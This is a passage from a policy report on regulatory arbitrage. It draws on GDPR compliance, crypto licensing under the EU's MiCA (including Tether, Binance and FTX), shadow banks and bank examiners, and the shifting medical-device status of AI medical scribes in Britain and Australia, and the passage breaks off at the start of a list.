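The number of European customers explains much of the difference. Microsoft and Facebook earned a great deal in Europe, while a local American paper earned very little from a reader in Madrid and could avoid the cost of compliance by blocking her. The number of European customers does not explain why Facebook changed its users' contracts. If the company really intended to treat everyone alike, the change saved it little day-to-day work, but it removed the legal risk of owing GDPR duties to another 1.5 billion people, who could otherwise have complained to a European regulator.

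### Privacy law between American states

Users' privacy rights also differ between US states. California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, and about twenty states now have broad privacy laws. Many commentators expected companies to apply California's rules nationwide because it would cost too much to separate Californians from everyone else. In November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would honour California's new rights throughout the country.

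Frankenreiter doubted that other firms would follow, given how many had separated Europeans from Americans, but acknowledged that states may be harder to tell apart than countries. An internet address is a poor guide to which state someone is in, and California's law protects residents even while they travel. But a company can ask people who request deletion which state they live in, which costs almost nothing. There is much less evidence on the state laws than on the GDPR, and a pledge from one company that had already built the tools for Europe is weak evidence of what others will do.

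State laws also differ in ways that make the strictest rules hard to identify. Frankenreiter calls two standards "nested" if meeting one automatically means meeting the other. If they are not nested, a firm that wants one national version has to combine the strictest parts of each, and the combination may be stricter than any legislature intended. Each new state law that departs from the others makes a single version more expensive to design.

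### Choosing Ireland

The GDPR also gives companies some choice of regulator. Under its "one-stop shop", a company with offices in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. This lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. Other national authorities can object, and if the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, which represents them all, settles the dispute by binding vote. A company without an EU office has no lead authority and can face each national regulator separately.

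Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases. The companies may have chosen Ireland for reasons other than privacy enforcement. SBS News reports that Facebook set up its Irish subsidiary in 2008 and took advantage of low corporate taxes. The one-stop shop began ten years later.

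Ireland's record gives some support to the charge of leniency. The commission proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. After other authorities objected, the board required a reassessment, and the commission fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. In a case about personalised advertising, the commission accepted the argument of Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Facebook, that its contract with users was a sufficient legal basis. The board rejected this, and in January 2023 the commission fined Meta a total of €390 million. Four months later Meta was fined €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although the commission had not wanted to impose a fine.

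These are the cases in which the authorities disagreed, so they probably make Ireland look more lenient than it usually is. They also show that other countries can correct a lenient lead authority, at least on the size of a fine. Delay is harder to correct. The advertising case began with complaints made on the day the GDPR took effect and ended more than four and a half years later, and Meta continued the practice throughout. A law the EU adopted in late 2025 will limit most cross-border investigations to 15 months, with a possible one-year extension.

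Ireland is not always lenient, either. The commission delayed Google's Bard in 2023 and persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' posts in 2024, as described earlier.

OpenAI's experience shows why a company might want a lead authority. In March 2023 the company had no establishment in the EU, and Italy's regulator, acting alone, ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with clearer information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In February 2024 it made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which made Ireland's regulator its lead authority. OpenAI may have had several reasons for choosing Ireland, but any EU office would have reduced the risk of separate orders from many countries.

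### What carries over to AI

Companies handle privacy rights one user at a time, so the same software can accept a deletion request from Lyon and refuse one from Dallas. But a second AI model for another country would need its own training and tests. The GDPR studies therefore probably understate how far careful training and testing would spread beyond the countries that require them.

The studies are a better guide to AI duties that a firm owes to individuals. The AI Act, for example, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. An employer could use the same job screener in Lyon and Dallas but explain its role only to applicants in Lyon. If employers behave like the websites in Frankenreiter's sample, most will give explanations only where the law requires them.

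Training data falls between the two. When a European objects to the use of her posts for training, the company leaves out only her data, but the resulting model is the same for everyone. The right to deletion is also harder to honour in a trained model than in an ordinary database, because a developer cannot easily find and remove one person's influence on the model.

Customer demand may matter less for AI safety than it did for privacy. People choosing a dating site can read its privacy promises, but few users can judge whether a developer tested its model well. Demand is therefore more likely to spread visible safeguards, such as parental controls, than careful testing.

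A developer could not avoid a duty to test its model by changing contracts as Facebook did. Facebook's change removed protections that it owed to each user separately. A developer that moved its American customers to a different subsidiary would still have to run the required tests for as long as it sold the same model in the EU, and those customers would still be using the tested model.

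## Do firms move to lighter regulators? Evidence from financial technology

Facebook put about 1.5 billion users beyond the GDPR's reach by changing a contract. Financial firms often have a stronger reason to do something similar, because many need a licence before they can trade and some of the rules add to the cost of every loan. Economists have measured how lenders respond. Crypto exchanges provide a more recent test, because all EU countries apply the same law to them and each exchange can choose which country will license it.

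### One token, several labels

A crypto token is an entry on a shared digital ledger that people can own and trade. Depending on the country and how it is sold, it may legally be a security like a share, a commodity like gold, electronic money like the balance on a prepaid card, or none of these.

In the United States, selling a token counts as selling a security if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's work. Whether a token's sale meets this test can depend on how it is sold and to whom. In July 2023 a federal judge held that the company Ripple had sold its token XRP as a security to institutions, but not to anonymous buyers on exchanges.

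The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) classifies tokens mainly by what their value is tied to. Tokens tied to one official currency are e-money tokens, and those tied to anything else, such as gold or several currencies, are asset-referenced tokens. Most others fall into a residual class with lighter duties. Tokens that work like shares stay under older securities law, and unique collectibles are largely unregulated.

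The table shows how three sets of rules treat one token, USDT. USDT is a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a constant value, in this case one US dollar. Its issuer, Tether, holds reserves to back it.

| | European Union | United States | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | E-money token from an unlicensed issuer | Treated as a commodity in a 2021 case; a new "payment stablecoin" class applies by 18 January 2027 at the latest | Stablecoin from an issuer without a local licence |
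| Who can buy it on a licensed exchange | Nobody | The general public | Professional investors, such as people with portfolios of at least HK$8 million |
| Main trigger | Tie to a single currency | The reserves and, under the new law, the issuer's approval | Place of issue and type of buyer |

The American position is the least settled. In April 2025, staff at the securities regulator said dollar stablecoins backed entirely by safe, liquid assets were not securities, but Tether's reserves also include gold and bitcoin. Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, an approved issuer's stablecoin will be neither a security nor a commodity. Exchanges have until July 2028 to stop selling stablecoins from unapproved issuers, except for some foreign issuers.

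Tether never obtained a European licence. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, objected to MiCA's rule that issuers keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits, or 60% for the largest issuers. He argued that a bank failure could then bring down a stablecoin. His concern was reasonable, since in March 2023 the rival stablecoin USDC briefly fell below 88 cents because its issuer, Circle, had $3.3 billion in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. Circle still accepted the European rules and obtained a French licence in 2024.

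By the end of March 2025, the large exchanges had ended ordinary trading in USDT for European customers and kept it for others, while Tether was withholding the token from the EU's licensed market. Tether moved its headquarters to El Salvador in January 2025, but this did not change how the EU classified it, because MiCA covers tokens offered in the EU wherever the issuer is based. In January 2026, Tether launched a second dollar token, USAT, for Americans through a federally chartered bank.

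Europe's strict classification does not seem to have made USDT safer elsewhere. In November 2025 the rating agency S&P cut its rating of the token's ability to hold its value to the weakest grade, citing a growing share of riskier reserves such as bitcoin. USDT still grew from about $140 billion in circulation at the start of 2025 to more than $180 billion a year later. Losing Europe's licensed exchanges was evidently not enough to make Tether hold safer reserves.

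### Mortgages and shadow banks

Business can shift to a lighter regime without any firm moving. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examines home loans in the United States, where shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new lending between 2007 and 2015. Shadow banks lend without taking deposits, so they escape the capital rules that require banks to fund part of each loan with their owners' money. Online "fintech" lenders grew especially fast.

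Buchak and colleagues used four events that increased the regulatory burden on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect payments on other lenders' loans, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and the closure of one federal supervisor, whose banks passed to another. These events affected some places more than others because local banks differed. The researchers used difference in differences, which compares the change in lending in heavily affected places with the change elsewhere over the same period. If bank lending fell by 10% in the first group and 4% in the second, for example, the estimated effect of the new burden would be a fall of six percentage points. Banks lent less where the burden rose most, and shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

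The four comparisons do not show how much of the national growth came from regulation, so the researchers built a model of the mortgage market to estimate it. In the model, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow bank growth and technology for 30%. A 2017 draft by Buchak and colleagues put the shares at 55% and 35%, so the exact figures depend on modelling choices, but regulation had the larger share in both. Fintech lenders also charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other lenders, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan. Many borrowers were apparently paying for convenience, which lighter regulation cannot explain.

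The banks in this study kept their label and their regulator but lent less, while other firms that already had a lighter label lent more. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that shadow banks replaced banks only in loans that are easy to sell on, because shadow banks lack the deposits to keep many loans themselves. Seru (2019), one of the four researchers, argued in a lecture that regulators should judge a rule for banks by its effect on banks and shadow banks together.

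In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma examined bank lending from 26 countries to about 120 others and found that banks sent more money to places with fewer regulations. The effect was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Lax rules alone did not attract much money. This suggests that a firm escaping strict rules is most likely to move to a rich country with reliable courts and slightly lighter regulation.

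### Lenient supervisors and bank failures

The Office of Thrift Supervision, the closed supervisor in the mortgage study, was involved in a well-known case of forum shopping. Its funding came from fees paid by the lenders it oversaw. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched its bank to this office from another federal supervisor. Countrywide needed a rescue takeover the next year, and two other lenders under the same office, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed. Congress abolished the office in 2010. The failures do not prove that its leniency caused them, since mortgage lenders of this kind were badly exposed to falling house prices under any supervisor.

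A better test comes from state-chartered banks, which federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, so the examiner changes while the bank and the rules stay the same. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners. Banks failed more often in states where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones.

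This is strong evidence that the supervisor matters as well as the legal class. Banks did not choose which examiner came in a given year, so the comparison is not distorted by riskier firms seeking out lenient supervisors. The link to failures is less certain because it is based on comparing states that may differ in other ways. The researchers traced part of the leniency to greater concern for the local economy and to differences in resources, and they found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

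### One licence for the whole EU

MiCA has covered crypto firms since the end of 2024. An exchange, or a company that stores customers' tokens, applies to one national authority, whose licence lets it serve the entire EU. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* points out that the application is the authority's best opportunity to check a firm before it reaches customers in other countries. Firms already operating legally had up to 18 months to obtain a licence.

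The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, expected forum shopping. In January 2025 it issued guidance meant to align national practice (ESMA, 2025). In April it began reviewing how Malta had licensed and supervised one crypto firm, which it did not name. According to BusinessNow.mt, reviewers gave Malta the top grade for staff and resources, the middle grade for supervision, and a partial pass for the licensing process. Malta had approved the firm while questions about its business plan, conflicts of interest, computer systems and money-laundering controls remained open.

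Malta's regulator stressed the review's favourable findings, saying they confirmed that it was "largely meeting expectations", and credited its speed to seven years of experience under an earlier Maltese crypto law (MFSA, 2025). Malta had also been strict under that law. Its head of supervision told BusinessNow.mt that more than 180 crypto companies had registered in the country but only 13 had obtained a licence. The review found one hasty approval by a regulator with a mixed record, but Malta does not license everyone.

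The French, Austrian and Italian regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) were less forgiving. In their September 2025 paper, *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework*, they asked for ESMA to license and supervise the largest firms directly. They accepted that a firm may serve all of Europe from one country, but warned that large platforms' choice of country could make national regulators compete. In CryptoSlate's *France moves to block crypto firms despite MiCA licenses*, the head of the AMF complained that firms were seeking out looser jurisdictions. The AMF also warned that host countries might have to use MiCA's emergency powers against firms licensed elsewhere.

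The three regulators also identified a safeguard that French customers could lose even if every regulator applied MiCA strictly. A 2019 French law had let France's regulator require an independent cybersecurity audit, but the European Commission took the view that MiCA does not allow authorities to require security certification before granting a licence. In this respect, the common European rule was weaker than the French one it replaced.

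### The deadline of July 2026

The transition ended on 1 July 2026, and most firms had not obtained a licence. Turner (2026), in *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway as Venga Joins the First Wave*, counted 244 licensed firms out of 3,000 previously registered. Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026) reported that fewer than one in five of more than 1,200 firms had a licence by May. The licence counts roughly agree, but the totals differ greatly, possibly because one firm could hold registrations in several countries.

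The clearest national figures come from the Czech Republic, which received more applications than any other EU country. According to the Czech National Bank's *MiCA* (2026), the bank had assessed 251 by the deadline and licensed 11 firms, or about 4%. Many applicants had only a virtual address, had no verifiable record or planned to operate abroad, and some applied repeatedly. These applicants look very much like forum shoppers, and the bank turned most of them away.

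Many firms may have applied more to gain time than to get a licence. Firms that applied during the transition could keep serving customers until the deadline, and 204 of the 251 applications came in that period. Even a firm that expected to be refused could therefore benefit from applying. The same incentive could arise under any law that lets products stay on the market while an authority decides, including medical device law when it moves software into a stricter class.

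Lawmakers are now considering the French, Austrian and Italian request. In September the European Commission opened a consultation on whether MiCA still fits the market (Cyprus Mail, *EU launches consultation on future of crypto regulation*, 2026). In early December a European Parliament committee voted 38 to 8 for a wider reform that would have ESMA supervise significant crypto firms (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes*, 2026). Parliament must still negotiate the final law with national governments.

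### An exchange that kept moving

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, began in China in 2017 and left for Japan within months, when China banned such exchanges. Japan's regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration, and Binance announced a move to Malta. Two years later the Maltese regulator said it had never licensed the company. For several years Binance said it had no headquarters, but it has since settled in Abu Dhabi.

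These moves were possible because Binance had no branches to close and its customers, who used the same website wherever the company was registered, hardly noticed. The moves postponed supervision, but in November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and to breaking sanctions law, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

That case also shows why an announced split needs checking. In 2019 Binance said it would block Americans from its main site and serve them through a separate company under American rules. Prosecutors found that employees had helped valuable American customers stay on the main site by hiding their locations. A regulator who read only Binance's terms of use would have concluded that Americans had the safer version.

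Binance applied for its EU licence in Greece. In Fortune's *Binance files for crucial EU wide license, creates Greek holding company* (2026), a spokesperson praised the country's strong regulatory environment. Whether Binance also expected a quicker answer there is unknown. In June, Europe Sun's *Binance set to lose approval to serve EU customers* reported that Greece was about to refuse the licence, and Binance withdrew its application. The Czech National Bank said the company must stop providing crypto services throughout the EU from 1 July.

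*Binance Still Onboarding EU Users Seven Weeks After MiCA Deadline* (Castro, 2026) reports that staff at the news site Sandmark opened a Binance account on 19 August with a European identity document and address, then deposited crypto. Binance was then seeking a licence in another member state. A regulator can refuse a firm, but an online exchange leaves only if it complies or authorities enforce the refusal.

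### Customer losses under different licences

The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment on crypto licences. FTX had moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas a year earlier and ran its international exchange from there. It also owned businesses with licences elsewhere, so its customers had different legal protection depending on which business they used. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing.

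| FTX business | Main regulator | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|
| International exchange | Bahamas | First repayments in February 2025, at the dollar value of November 2022 |
| FTX Japan | Japan | Withdrawals resumed in February 2023 |
| LedgerX, a derivatives exchange | United States | Stayed solvent; the estate sold it in 2023 |

Japan requires exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own and to hold at least 95% of customers' crypto offline, rules it tightened after large thefts. When the parent company failed, customers of its Japanese subsidiary got their bitcoin back after three months. Customers of the international exchange waited more than two years and were paid based on a bitcoin price below $17,000, although the price had since passed $90,000. The Japanese licence made a difference because it affected how the business stored assets.

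The comparison has weaknesses. FTX had bought the Japanese business only in 2022, so its separate systems may partly come from the previous owners. The comparison also covers only a few businesses, and Japan's regulator intervened quickly to keep assets in the country. Even so, the result fits the study of bank examiners, because a specific duty and a supervisor able to check it protected customers.

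Money-laundering penalties are a poor measure of which licence is safer, because a strict authority finds more violations. OKX, another large exchange, received its EU licence from Malta in January 2025. The next month, one of its companies pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money business and agreed to pay more than $500 million. In April, Malta's financial intelligence unit fined OKX's local company €1.1 million for earlier failings. The two cases concerned different companies and conduct, so the difference between the penalties does not measure Malta's leniency. But the guilty plea shows that a European licence is no proof of a clean record elsewhere. MiCA licences are too new to compare losses by licensing country.

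### How far the evidence applies to AI

Most AI systems need no licence, so AI firms usually can't choose which authority licenses them, as crypto firms could. They also avoid the check that stopped many crypto firms. The Czech and Greek authorities could refuse a licence to a weak applicant, but an AI firm that relabels its product may never deal with an official who can refuse it. Evidence from finance therefore probably overstates how much AI firms will shop for regulators and understates how often they will relabel their products.

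The costs of regulation also differ between banking and AI. A capital rule requires a bank to set aside money for each loan it keeps, so every additional loan is a reason to shift business to a lightly regulated lender. Large AI companies have much less reason to give up business because of fixed costs such as documentation and testing, though duties that require staff for every customer are more like capital rules.

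AI developers would also find it harder to move than exchanges do. Training a large model requires scarce specialist staff, a lot of electricity and data centres that take years to build. A developer that moved would still have to meet the AI Act's duties on products it sells in Europe, though moving could change which laws on development itself apply to it.

Companies that build products on someone else's model are much more mobile. A firm that sells a job screener using a licensed or downloaded model may have a dozen employees and no data centre, and it could change its legal home almost as easily as Binance did. Shadow banks faced a similar limit, since they took over loans they could sell on but not lending that needed a bank's own funds. Training will probably stay where the computers are, while applications shift towards firms and countries with lighter duties.

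## Does a new label change what firms do? Evidence from AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes. It transcribes the speech, and a language model, often trained by another company, condenses the transcript into a summary. Some scribes also write referral letters or propose billing codes, and some suggest diagnoses and treatments. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share of surveyed general practitioners (GPs) who used a scribe rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% by late 2025.

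AI scribes offer an unusually direct test of whether a product's legal classification changes what firms do. In June 2025 England's health service told staff that any scribe that summarises had to be a registered medical device. Thirteen months later the device regulator announced that such scribes are not devices, although the legal definition had not changed. Meanwhile, Australia's regulator spent a year identifying which scribes on its market had become devices without anyone registering them.

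### Summaries and suggestions

Regulators in all four places compared here distinguish software that writes down what doctor and patient said from software that adds its own clinical content. They disagree more about how to handle the second kind.

| | Scribe that only summarises | Scribe that also suggests diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Not a device | Device; Class IIa if it gives decisive information for a diagnosis, otherwise Class I |
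| Australia | Not a device | Device; needs registration unless it qualifies for a decision-support exemption |
| United States | Outside device law as record-keeping or administrative support | Outside device law if it meets the four decision-support conditions, otherwise a device |
| European Union | Contested, but probably outside device law if it adds nothing | Device, Class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI from August 2028 |

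Suppose a scribe lists three possible diagnoses and shows which parts of the conversation support each one. In the US, the scribe may fall outside medical device law because the doctor can check those reasons. In Australia, it may qualify for an exemption if it analyses no data from another medical device and shows how it reached its recommendations. But the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's device regulator, still treats an exempt scribe as a device. The supplier must notify the TGA and be able to show that the scribe meets the legal principles on safety and performance. In the EU, a notified body would have to assess the same scribe before sale.

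Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the United Kingdom, follows the EU's device regulation, so a supplier that sells the same scribe to hospitals in Leeds and Belfast has to classify it twice. The classification of a scribe that summarises is now clear in Leeds, but in Belfast the supplier must still decide, under the EU's test, whether summarising goes beyond storing and communicating data.

### Britain's thirteen months

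NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), the guidance advised hospitals and GP practices to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the effect on data protection and complete a risk assessment under DCB0160, an NHS safety standard. It was less definite about device law. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's note, Sinclair McAusland read it as matching the position of the UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), that a scribe is a device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose.

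A priority notice in June dropped the qualification about purpose. According to SSLMCs, the committees that represent GPs in Surrey and Sussex, its terms are that any scribe that summarises consultations needs at least Class I device status, that nobody should use a product that falls short of NHS standards, and that anyone who does is liable.

In October, NHS England made the requirement a condition for joining a new list of suppliers, which it announced in *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025). "Ambient voice technology" is the health service's name for AI scribes. Suppliers had to prove Class I registration and show how they monitored their product after sale. The list was available to hospitals by mid-January 2026.

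The reversal came on 29 July 2026 with the MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026). Under this guidance, a scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes, and leaves a clinician to review the result, is not a medical device. NHS England told hospitals of the change the same day in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter that the MHRA's chief executive co-signed.

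Parliament had not changed the definition of a medical device, which dates from 2002, but NHS England and the MHRA had applied different tests to it. NHS England had looked at what the software does, and treated producing a summary as enough to make it a medical device. The MHRA looked at what the maker intends the software for, and a summary that merely documents a consultation has no medical purpose, however useful a doctor may find it. The regulator compares such a scribe to software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts or reproduces a medical textbook on a screen.

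The two bodies also gave a policy reason in their letter. They wrote that the guidance reflects a call for a "risk-proportionate approach" from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body whose full recommendations appeared six weeks later. They also mentioned the government's ambition for the NHS to become the most AI-enabled health system in the world. That ambition put the MHRA under some pressure to make adoption easier, though it does not make the regulator's reading of the law wrong.

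### How many suppliers registered

*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a search for scribes on offer to British clinicians. In the first half of November 2025, five months after the priority notice, researchers searched the web, NHS portals and the MHRA's public register. Companies claimed Class I status for nine of the 118 products. The researchers could find six of those nine on the register, under the same company or one clearly linked to it.

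These numbers could reflect widespread disobedience, but they also have several possible innocent explanations. Fifteen of the products were not available to British users. Some may only transcribe, which the notice allowed without registration. Others may have been registered without advertising it, or may not have been sold to the NHS. Some suppliers may have believed that a summary has no medical purpose, a view the MHRA has since accepted. The survey has no earlier count for comparison, so it cannot show whether the notice persuaded anyone to register.

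Buyers could learn little from suppliers' claims. Three of the nine could not be matched to the register, and although 88 products carried a data protection statement, few offered evidence for it. The later NHS list was meant to fix this, but it relies on suppliers to certify themselves.

Buyers would have learned little about a scribe's accuracy from Class I status in any case. Device law sets no maximum error rate for a scribe, and registration is not an approval. The maker of a Class I device checks and registers its own product, and must then keep its safety documents, monitor the product in use and report serious incidents.

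Suppliers had to give more detailed information to join the NHS list than to register a Class I device. Applicants had to submit a document on their model's accuracy, limits and bias, evidence of benefit in the NHS, and a short video of each function in use. They also had to pass the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the health service's general checks on clinical safety, data protection and security. The staff who ran the list mainly checked that applications were complete, but a supplier that wanted NHS customers still had to write down how well its product worked, which Class I registration alone did not require.

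At least one firm wanted a stricter class than anyone required. Augnito announced in 2025 that it was working towards Class IIa, which involves an outside assessor, according to *NHS-Ready AI Medical Scribe*, a press release reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy. A plan in promotional material is weak evidence about safety, but it suggests that the supplier thought hospitals would pay for a higher class.

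### The nine examples

The MHRA explains its line with nine imaginary products.

| Example | What the scribe does | Device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the conversation | No |
| 2 | Summarises the conversation | No |
| 3 | Sorts information into problem lists, medication lists or order sets, and flags possible gaps | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms that the speakers used | No |
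| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary, with data from the patient's record | No |
| 6 | Summarises, and offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Summarises exactly as in Example 2, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| 8 | Saves its notes, chooses follow-up tests and orders them without a clinician's review | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses with little or no reasoning | Yes |

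In the first five examples, a clinician reviews the output and the software is not supposed to add anything new. In Example 6, the maker describes the product as administrative and puts a warning beside the insights button. The product is still a medical device, because the maker designed the button and mentions it in sales material. The MHRA adds that a warning is the weakest way to reduce a risk and that makers should first try to remove the risk through design.

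Examples 2 and 7 are the same software. The maker in Example 7 advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and those words alone make it a device. The MHRA does not assign it a class. But under the regulator's older software guidance, which the new document repeats, a claim to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks counts as allowing "direct diagnosis", which puts a product in Class IIa. Adding one sentence to a website could therefore take a product from no device duties to assessment by an outside body. Deleting the sentence would reverse this without changing the notes or the mistakes in them.

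A reasonable argument for treating the two differently is that a doctor who believes a scribe guides diagnosis may rely on it more and check it less, so the claim itself can add risk. This argument is strongest where doctors choose their own tools. In a hospital, managers buy the software and see the sales material, but the doctors who use it may never read that material.

In Example 4, the software may suggest the code for diabetes if the doctor said "diabetes", but it may not deduce diabetes from a conversation about thirst, weight loss and blood sugar. A programmer can write conventional software that respects this difference, but a language model may infer a diagnosis without being asked to. Although the MHRA recognises that such products sometimes go beyond their purpose or invent information, it holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new purpose. So a summariser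 that occasionally inserts a diagnosis nobody mentioned can stay outside device law. The MHRA expects makers to design against this, but its guidance is not binding and does not cover how to manage products that fall outside the definition of a medical device.

### The physicians' objection

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objected to the new guidance. It argues that scribes, which it calls "inference machines", do more than take dictation, because summarising with a language model involves selecting what is important enough to include. If a summary leaves out a symptom, the next doctor to read the record may make a different decision, whatever the maker intended. The college also pointed out that regulators may treat similar products differently because of their marketing, as Examples 2 and 7 illustrate.

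The point about omissions is the strongest part of the objection. The MHRA's first five examples all rely on a clinician to review the output, but a doctor reading a draft, especially at the end of a busy clinic, is much more likely to notice an invented drug than a missing remark, because nothing on the page draws attention to an omission. Checking a summary thoroughly means comparing it with the full transcript, which would use up much of the time the scribe saves.

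Whether Class I status would have helped is less clear. No outside body would have tested how often a scribe leaves things out, but the supplier would have had a legal duty to look for such failures after sale and report serious ones to a national regulator. The regulator could then have noticed the same fault in several hospitals. The college asks for continued oversight and systems to detect harm, both of which could exist without the device label.

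The college also fears a patchwork of scribes that cannot connect to patient records. This complaint is weaker because device status does not decide whether two programs can exchange data, and the July letter tells hospitals to buy scribes that connect to their record systems whatever their legal status. Nobody can yet check the college's other warning, that a serious failure now could lead to much harsher rules later.

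Australia's guidance gives the college's argument slightly more room. Its examples follow the British ones closely, often word for word, so one regulator evidently drew on the other's text. But the Australian version of Example 5 adds a condition. A scribe that drafts a discharge summary stays outside device law only if it does not decide which parts of the patient's record are relevant. Read strictly, this would catch many letter-writing tools, because a useful letter has to select from the record. Elsewhere, the guidance treats a scribe that selects information as a device only when the purpose is to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. The TGA will have to choose between the two readings, and under the strict one, the same letter-writing tool could be a device in Australia and ordinary software in Britain.

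### What remains without the label

Safety rules still apply in England to scribes outside device law. DCB0160 requires the hospital or practice that installs a scribe to assess the clinical risks, and a companion standard, DCB0129, requires the supplier to do the same for the product. Data protection law also still applies. In the July letter, NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to ensure that clinicians approve whatever a scribe writes before relying on it, that staff know its limits, that somebody monitors the risks, and that there is a clear way to report incidents. They also ask for contracts that let the hospital audit the supplier and respond when the supplier updates its AI model.

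When a scribe falls outside device law, the largest loss is the national regulator, which can act against a faulty device across the whole country at once. Much more then depends on whether each buyer notices a problem and passes it on. NHS organisations do share lessons with one another, as the letter encourages, but no device regulator collects the reports.

Small buyers may struggle with their share of the safety work. SSLMCs considered it unrealistic for every GP practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer, since training for practitioners cost £475 and places were limited. They wanted local NHS boards to fund a trained doctor for several practices. NHS England planned to publish example hazard logs, safety cases and data protection templates during 2026 and 2027, so some practices have had to do this work before the templates were ready. Testing a scribe once at the supplier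 costs less than testing it separately in thousands of practices, so the reversal makes some of the work more expensive by moving it to practices.

Suppliers that registered in 2025 must now decide whether to stay on the device register. Staying might reassure hospitals and prepare the company for more advanced features. But under the MHRA's reading, a plain summariser has no medical purpose and so does not belong on the register. To keep Class I status, the supplier would have to claim a medical purpose, and a claim about diagnosis could move the scribe into Class IIa. The July letter keeps the NHS supplier list open but does not state whether suppliers still need Class I registration to join. If they do, the health service requires suppliers of ordinary summarisers to hold a status that the regulator says they do not need. Comparing the MHRA's public register before and after July 2026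 would show how many suppliers left after the requirement lost its legal basis.

### Australia's review

The Australian evidence comes from AI scribes that their makers had always called administrative. In July 2025 the TGA finished a review of its rules for medical software, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and concluded that scribes needed a closer look. It had found some that proposed diagnoses or treatments. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes the TGA's view that such products need approval before sale and that their suppliers were potentially breaking the law.

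The TGA then identified about 100 suppliers and sent them a voluntary survey, which 40 answered. It examined the 12 most widely used products, including those from Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported in late October that eight of the 12 had functions that probably make them medical devices, two probably did not, and the TGA needed more information about the other two.

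Yesil, a doctor who writes about health AI, adds that none of the suppliers had registered their product as a device and that they relied on disclaimers instead. The TGA was more charitable and thought many suppliers "may not have previously considered" the rules. Each account could be true of some firms. But the question was not obscure, since two Australian suppliers had publicly answered it a year earlier.

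Eight out of 12 is a high share, and the popular products matter most for patients. But we can infer little from this share about the rest of the market, because the most popular scribes may have the most features, and the 60 or so suppliers that did not answer the survey may be better or worse.

The review also found that suppliers kept their products' original labels while adding functions that those labels didn't cover. The TGA noted that many of the products began as tools for transcription and paperwork.

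Tracey Duffy, who leads the TGA's product quality division, called this "scope creep" at a conference in August 2026. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that she also criticised the suppliers' safety work. The review team had found too little monitoring, feedback from products in use, and evidence that suppliers had dealt with foreseeable risks.

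The missing label may have caused the weak monitoring, since a firm that thinks its product is ordinary software has no reason to set up the monitoring that device law requires. But a firm with poor safety habits would probably also neglect to register, so carelessness could explain both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare registered scribes with unregistered ones, and if Yesil is right, none of the 12 was registered.

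The TGA has some evidence that a new class does not by itself change what firms do. Australia introduced new classification rules for medical software some years ago and gave suppliers an extended deadline of November 2024 to adapt. In a July 2026 TGA presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine acknowledges that many software devices remained non-compliant after that deadline, despite the agency's efforts to educate suppliers.

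### Stop, remove or register

A supplier whose scribe counts as a device has four options in Australia:

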